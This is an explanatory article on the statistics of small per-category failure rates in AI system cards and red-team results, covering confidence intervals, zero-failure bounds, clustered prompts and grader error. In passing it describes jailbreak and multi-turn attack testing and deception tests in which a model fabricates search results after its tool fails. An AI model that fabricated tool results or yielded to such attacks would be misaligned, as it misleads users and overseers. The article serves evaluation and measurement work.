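# Reading per-category rates of AI model misbehavior when each category has few test cases

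## What do per-category misbehavior tables report, and how many attempts lie behind each rate?

Companies that develop large language models test each new model for misbehavior before releasing it. The leading companies publish the results in a system card, a document that describes the model's training, abilities and risks. The tests include requests for help with crimes or weapons, attempts to trick the model into ignoring its safety training, tasks in which it might mislead its user, and harmless requests that it should answer. Red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses, report the same kind of results.

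An overall failure rate doesn't show where the failures are, so testers break the results down by category of risk or misbehavior, such as fraud, self-harm or extremism. A cell is one entry in this breakdown, for example one model's rate in one category. Readers tend to look first at the worst cell, or at one that has worsened since the previous model, and ask whether the developer should change a mitigation (a measure against misbehavior, such as retraining or an added filter). A rate from 5,000 attempts would help far more in answering that question than a rate from 50, but published tables often omit the number of attempts.

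### How testers make a cell

An attempt is one prompt or conversation that the tester runs against the model. The tester collects prompts for the category, records the model's responses and passes them to a grader, which is a person or, more often, another language model using written criteria. The grader marks each response as a failure or not, and the failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts. Many system cards print the share of safe responses instead, so a 4% failure rate appears as 96% or 0.960.

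When the attempts are deliberate attacks, testers call the failure rate an attack success rate. An attack can be a plain harmful request or a jailbreak, which is a prompt or conversation built to get around the refusals a model learned in training. For the multi-turn tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company's policy experts specify a user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays that user. Each conversation counts as one attempt and passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

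Other tests use a different unit. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that model's August update, reports the share of the model's messages that comply with policy in simulated mental-health conversations, so one long conversation contributes many messages. For jailbreaks, it reports the defending model's worst-case success rate. OpenAI expects this rate to vary more when the attacker has a larger budget, because the model and the grader must then both be robust in every scenario.

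Deception tests don't need a harmful request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one deception test on coding and another in which the model's search tool is broken. The model fails the second test if it presents invented findings as search results instead of reporting that the search failed. A grader can only detect this with a record of what the tool returned.

The over-refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the model declines. It belongs beside the attack success rate, because a model that refused everything would block every attack. Lowering the attack success rate does not always raise over-refusal by the same amount. With no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation), Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused no benign ones. With the prompt that Anthropic uses on its consumer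 site, it gave harmless responses to 99.53% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of benign ones.

All these counts depend on what the grader counts as misbehavior. In one of Anthropic's tests on illegal substances, the model declined to name an injection dose and then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's conservative grading of this test flagged many responses that discouraged drug use but contained procedural detail. Its new test of influence operations counts partial help towards a harmful end as harmful. Each multi-turn category has its own rubric, so Anthropic warns against comparing scores across categories. A category can look worse than another because its rubric is stricter, even if the grader makes no mistakes.

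### An invented table and the terms for reading it

Suppose that a developer runs 20 attempts in each of ten categories on a new model. The counts below are invented.

| Category | Attempts | Failures | Observed failure rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Biological weapons | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Cyberattack | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Fraud | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Self-harm | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Hate | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Extremism | 20 | 2 | 10% |
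| Illegal drugs | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Sexual content | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| Surveillance | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Election manipulation | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| **All categories** | **200** | **20** | **10%** |

The previous version of the model failed once in 20 attempts on illegal drugs. The new version appears to fail six times as often in this category, which is also three times its own average rate. Each failure moves a category's rate by five percentage points.

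The 30% for illegal drugs is an observed rate. The true rate is the share of attempts that would fail if the developer could run an unlimited number of the same kind. Sampling error is the part of the gap between the two that comes from chance in which attempts were tested, and it is large with only 20 attempts. If a category's true rate were exactly 10%, 20 independent attempts would produce exactly two failures only 29% of the time, none 12% of the time, and four or more 13% of the time.

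A confidence interval gives a range of true rates compatible with the observed count. For six failures in 20, the standard exact method, called Clopper-Pearson, gives a 95% interval from about 12% to 54%. If the test were repeated many times, at least 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true rate.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if a given assumption were true. If the true rate for illegal drugs is 10%, the probability of six or more failures in 20 attempts is 1.1%, which is the p-value. Researchers often call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%. The 1.1% is not the probability that the true rate is 10%. The calculation also assumes that the developer picked out illegal drugs before seeing the results, but the category drew attention because it was the worst of ten.

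Calculating a probability for the true rate itself requires a prior, the probability assigned to each possible rate before seeing the data. Updating the prior with the data gives the posterior. Suppose for simplicity that the true rate for illegal drugs can only be 10% or 30%. Six failures in 20 would occur 19% of the time at the higher rate and 0.9% of the time at the lower, so this result is about 22 times as likely at the higher rate. A tester who began with even odds should end up 96% sure of the higher rate. A tester who began by giving it one chance in ten, perhaps because most categories in the past had turned out alike, should end up about 71% sure from the same data.

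### What the labs print

Anthropic tests single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, which makes 112 combinations. Its main table pools them all into one rate per model, which is 94.67% ± 0.73 for Claude Fable 5.1 without a system prompt and 96.34% ± 0.16 for the earlier Claude Opus 5. In the text, Anthropic attributes most of the drop to illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. Child safety and self-harm have their own tables, and charts show the multi-turn results by category.

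Three weeks later, the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again described the changes by category in prose. The new model did slightly worse than Opus 5 on single requests, mainly those about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. Its election-integrity results were slightly lower but within the margin of error.

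The number of attempts is public for a few tests. The influence-operations test for Fable 5.1 has 160 conversations, ten for each of sixteen scenarios. Gray Swan, an outside security firm, ran an automated attacker against the same model with 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use queries (ones with both legitimate and harmful uses). The attacker extracted useful information for none of the harmful queries and two of the dual-use ones. A reader can compute a confidence interval from these counts alone, but it would treat the queries as independent.

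OpenAI's August table lists eight categories in rows and six model versions in columns. Each cell shows the share of responses that did not break the relevant policy, to three decimal places, without a margin of error or the number of attempts. OpenAI drew the conversations from real use and chose cases that its existing models were not yet handling ideally, so it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. It ran the models without the product's outer safeguards.

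OpenAI compares GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger of the two new models, with the version of GPT-5.5 Instant that it replaced, and finds "no statistically significant difference" in any category except gore and sexual content. That may well be right, but nobody outside the company can check it from the table, because a significance test needs the number of attempts, which the table doesn't give.

Later cards keep the same broad divisions. OpenAI's October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has sections on challenging prompts, jailbreaks and deception, and its November card, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), also has a section on deception. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's November card and covered its chapter on safeguards and harmlessness under the same title as in September.

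### Working back to the number of attempts

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed nine public disclosures by AI developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and attempts for a yes-or-no harm rate. None of the results came with the information readers would need about how attempts depend on one another. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it covers documents from 2023 to May 2025, so its findings may not apply to cards published in 2026.

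Exact counts also need a unit. Kaur cites the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The figure counts prompts, so the number of harmful responses is unknown, even though users receive responses. Kaur proposes that developers publish the number of attempts, the number of failures in the same unit and the number of responses per prompt for every category, all of which they already have when they finish a test.

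If a card gives several rates for the same test set but not the number of attempts, *n*, readers can sometimes work it out, because every rate must be a whole multiple of 1/*n*. In OpenAI's August table, the extremism row contains only three different values, 0.943, 0.925 and 0.906, which are about 0.019 apart. The smallest *n* that yields all three is 53. For hate, the values are 1.000, 0.982 and 0.965, and the smallest *n* is 57.

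| Model version | Extremism rate | Safe out of 53 (inferred) | Hate rate | Safe out of 57 (inferred) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.943 | 50 | 1.000 | 57 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.925 | 49 | 1.000 | 57 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | 0.943 | 50 | 1.000 | 57 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | 0.943 | 50 | 0.965 | 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 0.906 | 48 | 0.982 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 0.925 | 49 | 0.965 | 55 |

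On this reading, the extremism score fell between June and GPT-5.6 Sol because the number of unsafe conversations rose from three to five. The hate score fell from perfect between May and June, also because of two more unsafe conversations.

The counts are an inference, and OpenAI has not confirmed them. The extremism fit is unlikely to be a coincidence, since three random rates, each given to three decimals, would share a denominator of 53 or less at most about once in 500 tries. But multiples of 53 and 57 fit equally well, so the extremism set could hold 106 or 159 conversations, and the hate set 114 or 171. A few other sizes also fit, such as 113 for hate, and above 1,000 attempts every three-decimal rate is possible.

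The gore row gives a reason to take the larger sizes seriously. Four of its six rates (0.797, 0.812, 0.827 and 0.865) match whole counts out of 133, but 0.604 and 0.765 do not. The number of graded responses may have varied slightly between models, or the set may be larger. OpenAI's interpretation of the results supports a larger set. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller new model, performs comparably to its predecessor except on gore, where Luna's score rose from 0.827 to 0.865. Out of 133 conversations, that is a net gain of five. Even if only five conversations changed, all for the better, the p-value would be 0.06 (the probability that five coin tosses all land on the same side), which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. If OpenAI based the exception on a significance test, there were probably more than 133 attempts, and the extremism and hate sets may also be larger than their minimum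 sizes.

Anthropic's margins allow a different calculation. Suppose that a margin is half the width of a 95% interval and that the attempts are independent. With *p* for the observed rate, the number of attempts is then roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / margin²

In the multi-turn test on suicide and self-harm, without a system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in 60% ± 14 of conversations and Claude Opus 5 in 69% ± 9. The formula gives about 47 conversations for Fable 5.1 and about 101 for Opus 5. The doubling makes sense because Anthropic pools runs with and without extended reasoning for models that offer both, and Fable 5.1 always reasons first. With about 47 conversations, the six-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5, at 54%, amounts to about three conversations, and Anthropic describes the two models' overall performance in this area as comparable. If the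 margin is instead a single standard error, a narrower measure of sampling error, the test of Fable 5.1 had only about 12 conversations.

The formula is unreliable for the pooled single-request results. For Fable 5.1, it gives about 3,600 attempts without a system prompt and about 28,000 with one. Either Anthropic ran far more attempts with a system prompt, or its margins of error also account for other factors, such as similarity between related prompts.

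## How much can a single small cell tell us, and what does zero failures mean?

Twenty attempts give only a rough estimate of a failure rate. In the invented table, the zero failures on biological weapons are compatible with any true rate up to about 14%. That bound and the earlier interval for illegal drugs, 12% to 54%, both come from the binomial model, which underlies nearly every interval for a single rate.

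### The binomial model and four intervals

Suppose that every attempt fails with the same probability *p* and that no attempt affects another. The probability of exactly *k* failures in *n* attempts is then

P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* attempts fail. The prompts need not be equally difficult. If the tester draws each one independently from the same large pool, *p* is the average failure rate over the pool.

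A tester knows *k* and wants *p*. The most common method takes the observed rate, *p̂* = *k*/*n*, and extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of it:

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*)

The central limit theorem justifies this for large samples, because it implies that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal (bell) curve. 95% of that curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. For six failures in 20, this approximation gives a range of 10% to 50%.

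The Wilson interval also uses the normal curve, but it calculates the standard error from each candidate true rate instead of from the observed one. It contains every *p* that lies within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of *p̂*. Solving for *p*, with *z* = 1.96, gives

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial probabilities directly. Its lower end is the failure rate at which *k* or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which *k* or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Software computes both ends from the Beta distribution, a family of distributions over values between 0 and 1. The lower end is the 2.5% point of Beta(*k*, *n* − *k* + 1), and the upper end is the 97.5% point of Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k*).

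The Bayesian method also uses a Beta distribution. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely beforehand, the posterior is Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*). For illegal drugs this is Beta(7, 15), which has a mean of 32%. Given that prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying between 15% and 52%, whereas a 95% confidence interval can't be interpreted this way.

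These are the 95% intervals for every count in the invented table:

| Failures in 20 | Categories | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta posterior |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | Biological weapons | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% | 0% to 17% | 0.1% to 16% |
| 1 | Cyberattack, self-harm, hate | −5% to 15% | 1% to 24% | 0.1% to 25% | 1% to 24% |
| 2 | Fraud, extremism, surveillance, election manipulation | −3% to 23% | 3% to 30% | 1% to 32% | 3% to 30% |
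| 3 | Sexual content | −1% to 31% | 5% to 36% | 3% to 38% | 5% to 36% |
| 6 | Illegal drugs | 10% to 50% | 15% to 52% | 12% to 54% | 15% to 52% |

The choice of method matters much less in a large cell. With 1,500 failures in 5,000 attempts, all four methods give an interval of about 29% to 31%.

### Why the normal approximation fails in small cells

The normal approximation gives a usable interval for only one of the ten categories. With 20 attempts, the interval's lower end falls below zero when there are one, two or three failures. With no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point zero, even though 20 attempts without a failure don't prove that the model never fails.

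These intervals also miss the true rate too often. If a category's true rate is 5%, 36% of tests with 20 attempts will produce no failures, and the interval for each of those tests will be 0% to 0%. Overall, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only 64% of the time when that rate is 5%, and 88% of the time when it is 10%. At these two rates, the Wilson interval contains the true rate 92% and 96% of the time, and the Clopper-Pearson interval 98% and 99%.

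In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) called the coverage of the normal approximation chaotic and found that textbook rules for when it is safe are unreliable. For small samples, they recommended the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100% than the uniform prior does.

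The method nevertheless became standard advice for testing language models. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), who works at Anthropic, recommended that developers report a standard error and the number of questions with every score, and compute the interval with the formula above. Miller said the theorem applies to tests with "a large number of questions". In a worked example with invented parameters, a test needed 969 independent questions to detect a three-point difference between two models 80% of the time. Miller concluded that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions.

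Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, replied that specialised tests are often far smaller, and that a large benchmark split into subtasks becomes a set of small ones. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, simulated 200 tests per rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval from the central limit theorem contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results, also fell short of their nominal level. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which came close to their nominal levels. Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

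The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points is an average over true rates from 0% to 100%. It understates the problem for safety tests, where failure rates are usually near zero and the approximation is at its worst. With 100 attempts and a true rate of 1%, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time, again mostly because of tests with no failures.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. In one of Miller's examples, a model scores 83.6% on a coding test with 164 questions. The normal approximation gives an interval of 78% to 89%, and Wilson gives 77% to 88%. The approximation works there because the model got about 27 questions wrong, but it would be unreliable for a test of 5,000 attempts with a single failure. The number of failures therefore matters as well as the number of attempts. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size above which the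 normal approximation becomes safe, and point out that the better methods are as easy to run and do no worse on large samples.

### Impossible margins in a published system card

The same problems appear in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1. In single-request tests on child safety without a system prompt, the model's harmless rate was 99.90% (± 0.15%), so the range extends to 100.05%, above the possible maximum. If the attempts were independent, that margin would correspond to roughly 1,700 attempts and about two failures. Even a cell that large can have too few failures for a symmetric margin.

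In multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, with the consumer site's system prompt, the model responded appropriately 94% (± 7%) of the time, a range that ends at an impossible 101%. The scores and margins for this model are consistent with a test of 50 conversations, 47 of them handled appropriately. The Wilson interval would then be 84% to 98%, with a lower end below the 87% implied by the printed margin. The earlier Claude Fable 5 scored 100% on the same measure, with no margin given. If it was also tested on 50 conversations, its true failure rate could be almost 6%.

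Anthropic states that the election-integrity test has 300 harmful and 300 benign prompts, so we don't have to infer its size. Without a system prompt, the model's harmless rate was 99.67% (± 0.66%), which is one failure in 300. One standard error would be 0.33 points, so the printed margin must be a 95% margin. With the consumer site's prompt, the score was 100%, and the card gives no margin. That score is uncertain too, because 300 attempts without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 1%.

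Some recent papers do better by reporting sample sizes and margins of error. Human raters for *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how models adapt to a user's state, found 13 safety failures in 360 cases. The paper reports a rate of 3.61%, with an exact 95% interval of 1.94% to 6.10%. *ShallowDefend* (2026), on defending models in multi-turn conversations, reports a Wilson margin and the number of dialogues, from 300 to 1,400, for every safety cell.

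### The rule of three

When there are no failures, the exact upper bound has a simple formula. The probability that all *n* attempts pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% probability:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For the 20 attempts on biological weapons, this gives an upper bound of 13.9%. The bound is one-sided, with all of the 5% error on the high side. The two-sided interval in the table above has only 2.5% on that side, so it extends to 17%.

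Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. It gives 15% for 20 attempts, slightly above the exact bound, and 1% for 300. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended that surgeons use it for complications they had not yet seen, and stated it for more than 30 patients. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the warning that observing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero.

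A clean result also cannot establish that the true rate is above zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies Clopper-Pearson to harmful outputs and notes that, when harm is rare, the lower bound usually stays at zero unless the tester draws an extremely large number of samples.

When a cell has no failures, the Bayesian estimate depends heavily on the prior. After 20 attempts with no failures, the uniform prior gives a mean of 4.5% and a one-sided 95% upper bound of 13.3%, while the Jeffreys prior gives 2.4% and 9.0%. Both priors are meant to add little information, yet one mean is nearly twice the other. If a developer instead starts with a Beta(1, 99) prior, which has a mean of 1%, the bound after the same 20 attempts is 2.5%, almost entirely because of the prior.

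Bowyer and colleagues use the uniform prior so that the test results alone determine the error bars. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* instead recommends including all available information in the prior and basing decisions on the whole posterior rather than a cautious upper bound. For a published cell, the uniform prior or Clopper-Pearson seems the better default, because outsiders can reproduce the result without accepting the developer's beliefs. An internal decision may well need the fuller analysis.

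Combining separate upper bounds also gives too high a bound overall, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. If all ten invented categories had no failures, each would have an upper bound of 14%, and so would the average of the ten bounds. But pooling the 200 attempts would give an upper bound of 1.5% on the average rate. If all ten true rates were near their upper limits, seeing no failures would be very unlikely.

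### How far a clean result should change a belief

An upper bound does not tell a reader how much to change their mind. Kaur approaches this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. In Kaur's main example, the true rate is either at some elevated level, *p*₁, or at half that level, *p*₀. For *n* attempts without a failure, the ratio is

[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]^*n*

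If a model has no failures on 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, that result is 0.073 times as likely under a true failure rate of 1% as under 0.5%. It cuts the odds on the higher rate by a factor of about 14, so someone who began with even odds should end up 93% sure of the lower one. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the same person should end up only 56% sure. The 20 clean attempts on biological weapons would shift the odds by a factor of three between 10% and 5%, but only 1.1 between 1% and 0.5%.

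Kaur also calculates how often a model with a given failure rate *p* would get through *n* attempts without failing, and calls this false certification. The table repeats most of Kaur's results and adds a column for 20 attempts, calculated with the same formula, (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| True failure rate | 20 attempts | 250 | 520 | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 81.8% | 8.1% | 0.5% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
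| 0.1% | 98.0% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | <0.1% |
| 0.001% | >99.9% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A model that fails once in 100 attempts would usually pass a 20-attempt test without a failure. To keep the chance of such a false pass below 5%, a test needs 299 attempts if the true failure rate is 1% and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%. This is roughly three divided by the failure rate, a rearrangement of the rule of three. Of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed, seven have at least 299 items, but the largest has only 2,100.

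Kaur uses "evidential ceiling" to mean the most that one result can shift the odds on a fixed testing budget. Suppose a developer can run at most 100,000 attempts and wants a clean result to at least halve the odds on the elevated rate. That is impossible if the elevated rate is below about 0.0014%, or one failure in 72,000. The shift needs to be larger when the potential mistake is more serious. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start even, the clean result must cut them by a factor of 100. This takes 915 attempts if the elevated rate is 1% and 9,204 if it is 0.1%.

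### When one failure is more informative than none

Kaur shows that zero failures can be stronger evidence than a single failure, depending on the rates in question. With 520 prompts and the same pair of hypotheses, the two results are equally informative when the elevated rate is about 0.13%, or one in 750. Zero failures is stronger evidence if the elevated rate is higher than that, and a single failure is stronger if it is lower.

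At a 1% failure rate, a tester should expect about five failures in 520 prompts, so seeing only one is evidence for the lower rate, though weaker evidence than seeing none. At 0.01%, almost every test would produce zero failures under either hypothesis, so that result hardly changes the odds. A single failure is nearly twice as likely under the higher rate, so seeing one nearly doubles the odds of that rate.

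The crossing point is close to ln 2/*n* when one rate is half the other, or about 3.5% for a cell with 20 attempts. A developer who worries about much rarer failures, as seems likely for biological weapons, learns more from one failure than from a cell with none. A failure that testers can reproduce also shows that the model is capable of the behaviour, which no number of attempts without a failure can rule out.

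These calculations also apply to attack campaigns. Suppose that a skilled attacker would break an unsafe model in 90% of campaigns and a safe one in 10%. One failed campaign would then cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no misbehavior to shift the odds as much between misbehavior rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If the attacker would break the safe model in 85% of campaigns, however, even five failed campaigns would cut the odds by slightly less than a factor of nine. The campaign percentages are illustrative, and developers almost never publish the measurements needed to replace them.

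### What the calculations assume

All these results need a fixed scoring rule. A clean sheet under lenient grading criteria is no evidence about the rate under strict ones.

They also need independent attempts. An attacker who sends 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, has made one attempt in Kaur's sense. Benchmarks often contain many versions of the same request, and statisticians correct for this with a design effect, which reduces the number of attempts a cell counts as. In the extreme case, the 20 attempts on biological weapons could be paraphrases of one request that the model always refuses. They would then count as one attempt, and the exact upper bound after one clean attempt is 95%.

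## When do repeated prompts and grading errors make a cell less informative than it looks?

The intervals for single cells assume that attempts are independent and that every grade is correct. Both assumptions often fail, because testers run the same scenario many times and graders make mistakes. When attempts are related, the calculated interval is usually too narrow. Grading errors can bias the measured rate, and running more attempts does not correct that bias.

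### Attempts that share a scenario

A cluster is a group of attempts with something in common, such as a scenario, a template or a request. If a model fails one attempt in a cluster, it is more likely to fail the others. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results within a cluster are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different clusters, and 1 if they are always the same.

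Suppose that a test has *n* attempts in clusters of *m*, with an average failure rate of *p*. The result of one attempt has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and two attempts in the same cluster have covariance ρ*p*(1 − *p*). A cluster contains *m* attempts and *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, so its number of failures has variance

*m* × *p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

If the clusters are independent, their variances add. Dividing the total by *n*² gives the variance of the observed failure rate:

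*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The term in brackets is the design effect. Without it, the formula gives the variance for independent attempts. Dividing *n* by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent attempts that would carry as much information.

Anthropic's influence-operations test for Claude Fable 5.1 has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. The table shows how many independent conversations these 160 are equivalent to at different within-scenario correlations, and the approximate 95% margin of error if the observed failure rate were 30%.

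| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Margin at a 30% failure rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 160 | ±7 points |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 84 | ±10 points |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 29 | ±17 points |
| 1 | 10 | 16 | ±22 points |

Testers cannot calculate ρ from the overall failure rate and have to estimate it from the results for each scenario. Kaur recommends publishing either ρ or the effective sample size.

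More conversations per scenario would help only up to a point, because as *m* grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of scenarios divided by ρ. For this test, that limit is 32 if ρ is 0.5. Deception tests are especially likely to run into this limit because a scenario such as a broken search tool needs a staged environment, so a tester may build only a few and sample each one many times. If ρ is 0.5, five scenarios run 200 times each give about as much information as ten independent attempts. Fifty scenarios run 20 times each also make 1,000 attempts, but they give about as much information as 95 independent ones.

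The correction matters when the tester wants to know about scenarios outside the test. If the tester only wants to know how often the model deceives users in those five scenarios, 1,000 attempts give a precise estimate.

Clustering also weakens the evidence from the invented table. Suppose that the 20 attempts in each category were four requests sampled five times each, with ρ at 0.5. Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size, here 6.7, into the exact interval formula, which requires a whole number of independent attempts. A beta-binomial model is better. It gives each request its own failure rate, drawn from a Beta distribution. With an average rate of 10%, the probability of six or more failures in 20 is 8%, compared with 1.1% for independent attempts, and the probability of no failures rises from 12% to 39%. A bad result for illegal drugs and a clean one for biological weapons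 would both be less surprising under this model.

### Two units in the Claude 2 disclosure

The unit of counting matters in the Claude 2 result, where 4 of 328 prompts were flagged and five responses were sampled per prompt. Kaur calculates an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that draw a harmful response. This interval counts each prompt as one attempt, so similarity among a prompt's five responses does not affect the interval.

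A reader can only put bounds on the rate per response. If Anthropic flagged a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses was worse than the fixed refusal, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.2% to 1.2%. According to the model card, about half of the sampled responses to one flagged prompt were affected. Failures were therefore concentrated in a few prompts, so an interval that treated all 1,640 responses as independent would be too narrow.

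### Finding clusters in the prompts

Clusters are obvious when a tester samples the same prompt repeatedly, but differently worded prompts can also be near-duplicates. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) looked for such clusters with embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. They measured clustering in 15 test sets or subsets with the Hopkins statistic, which is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for tight clusters. Values ranged from 0.61, for copyright requests in the safety benchmark HarmBench, to 0.90.

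The clustering model treats the number of clusters as unknown. For each possible number, it groups the prompts by the similarity of their embeddings and gives each cluster a single success rate with a uniform prior. It gives more weight to groupings that fit the observed results better. The overall rate is the average across clusters, so twenty versions of one request count no more than a single unusual request.

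Llewellyn and colleagues tested a clustered estimate on two small language models, using four sets of 36 to 64 attack prompts with 25 samples per prompt. Prediction errors fell by 4% to 73%, and the usual methods had overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. In one set, the attacks try to make a model print control codes that can disrupt a terminal. The ordinary success rates for this set were 31% for the first model and 21% for the second. The clustered estimates were 26% and 24%. When people drew the clusters, the order reversed, with estimates of 20% and 23%.

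The new intervals were often narrower than the ordinary ones. For the first model on the control-code attacks, the interval shrank from 22%–40% to 24%–28%. A correction that reduces the number of independent prompts would normally widen the interval. This one can narrow it because the statistical model averages over the clusters in the test and adds no uncertainty for topics that the test left out. The design effect is the better guide when a tester wants to generalise to new topics.

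### How grading errors change a rate

Two numbers describe a grader that answers yes or no. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it passes. If the true failure rate is *p*, the expected share of flagged attempts is

sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

If a category's true failure rate is 5%, 50 of 1,000 responses are real failures. A grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 45 of them. It also flags 5% of the 950 acceptable responses, or about 48. The reported failure rate is 9.25%, and about half the flags are wrong.

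False alarms outnumber missed failures because acceptable responses are much more common than failures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the true failure rate at which the two kinds of error cancel out, which is 33% for this grader. When the true rate is lower than that, the reported rate is too high on average, and when it is higher, the reported rate is too low. A model that never failed would still be flagged at least once in 64% of cells with 20 attempts.

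A grader with low sensitivity can instead make the failure rate look too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language-model graders for agents that carry out transactions, found a case in which the grader flagged nothing. It concludes that a near-zero flagged rate is weak evidence about the true rate when the grader misses most failures. The same applies to the 20 clean attempts on biological weapons, which gave an upper bound of 14%. If the grader caught only a fifth of real failures and raised no false alarms, the bound would be 70%.

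### Correcting a small cell

Solving the formula for *p* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

*p* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the grader above, the correction turns a flagged share of 9.25% into (0.0925 − 0.05)/0.85, or 5%, which is the correct rate. The correction is much less useful in a cell with 20 attempts. The table assumes 90% sensitivity and three values for specificity.

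| Flagged in 20 | Reported rate | Corrected, 99% specificity | Corrected, 95% specificity | Corrected, 90% specificity |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | −1% | −6% | −13% |
| 1 | 5% | 4% | 0% | −6% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 6% | 0% |
| 3 | 15% | 16% | 12% | 6% |
| 6 | 30% | 33% | 29% | 25% |

Negative rates are impossible, so testers replace them with zero. The corrected rate can be negative because the correction subtracts the expected number of false alarms, and a small cell can easily have fewer flags than that. Two flags could mean a true rate of 10% or zero, depending on the specificity. Testers estimate specificity by having people label a calibration set. If they checked 20 acceptable responses and found one false alarm, the exact interval for specificity would be 75% to 99.9%, which covers all three columns.

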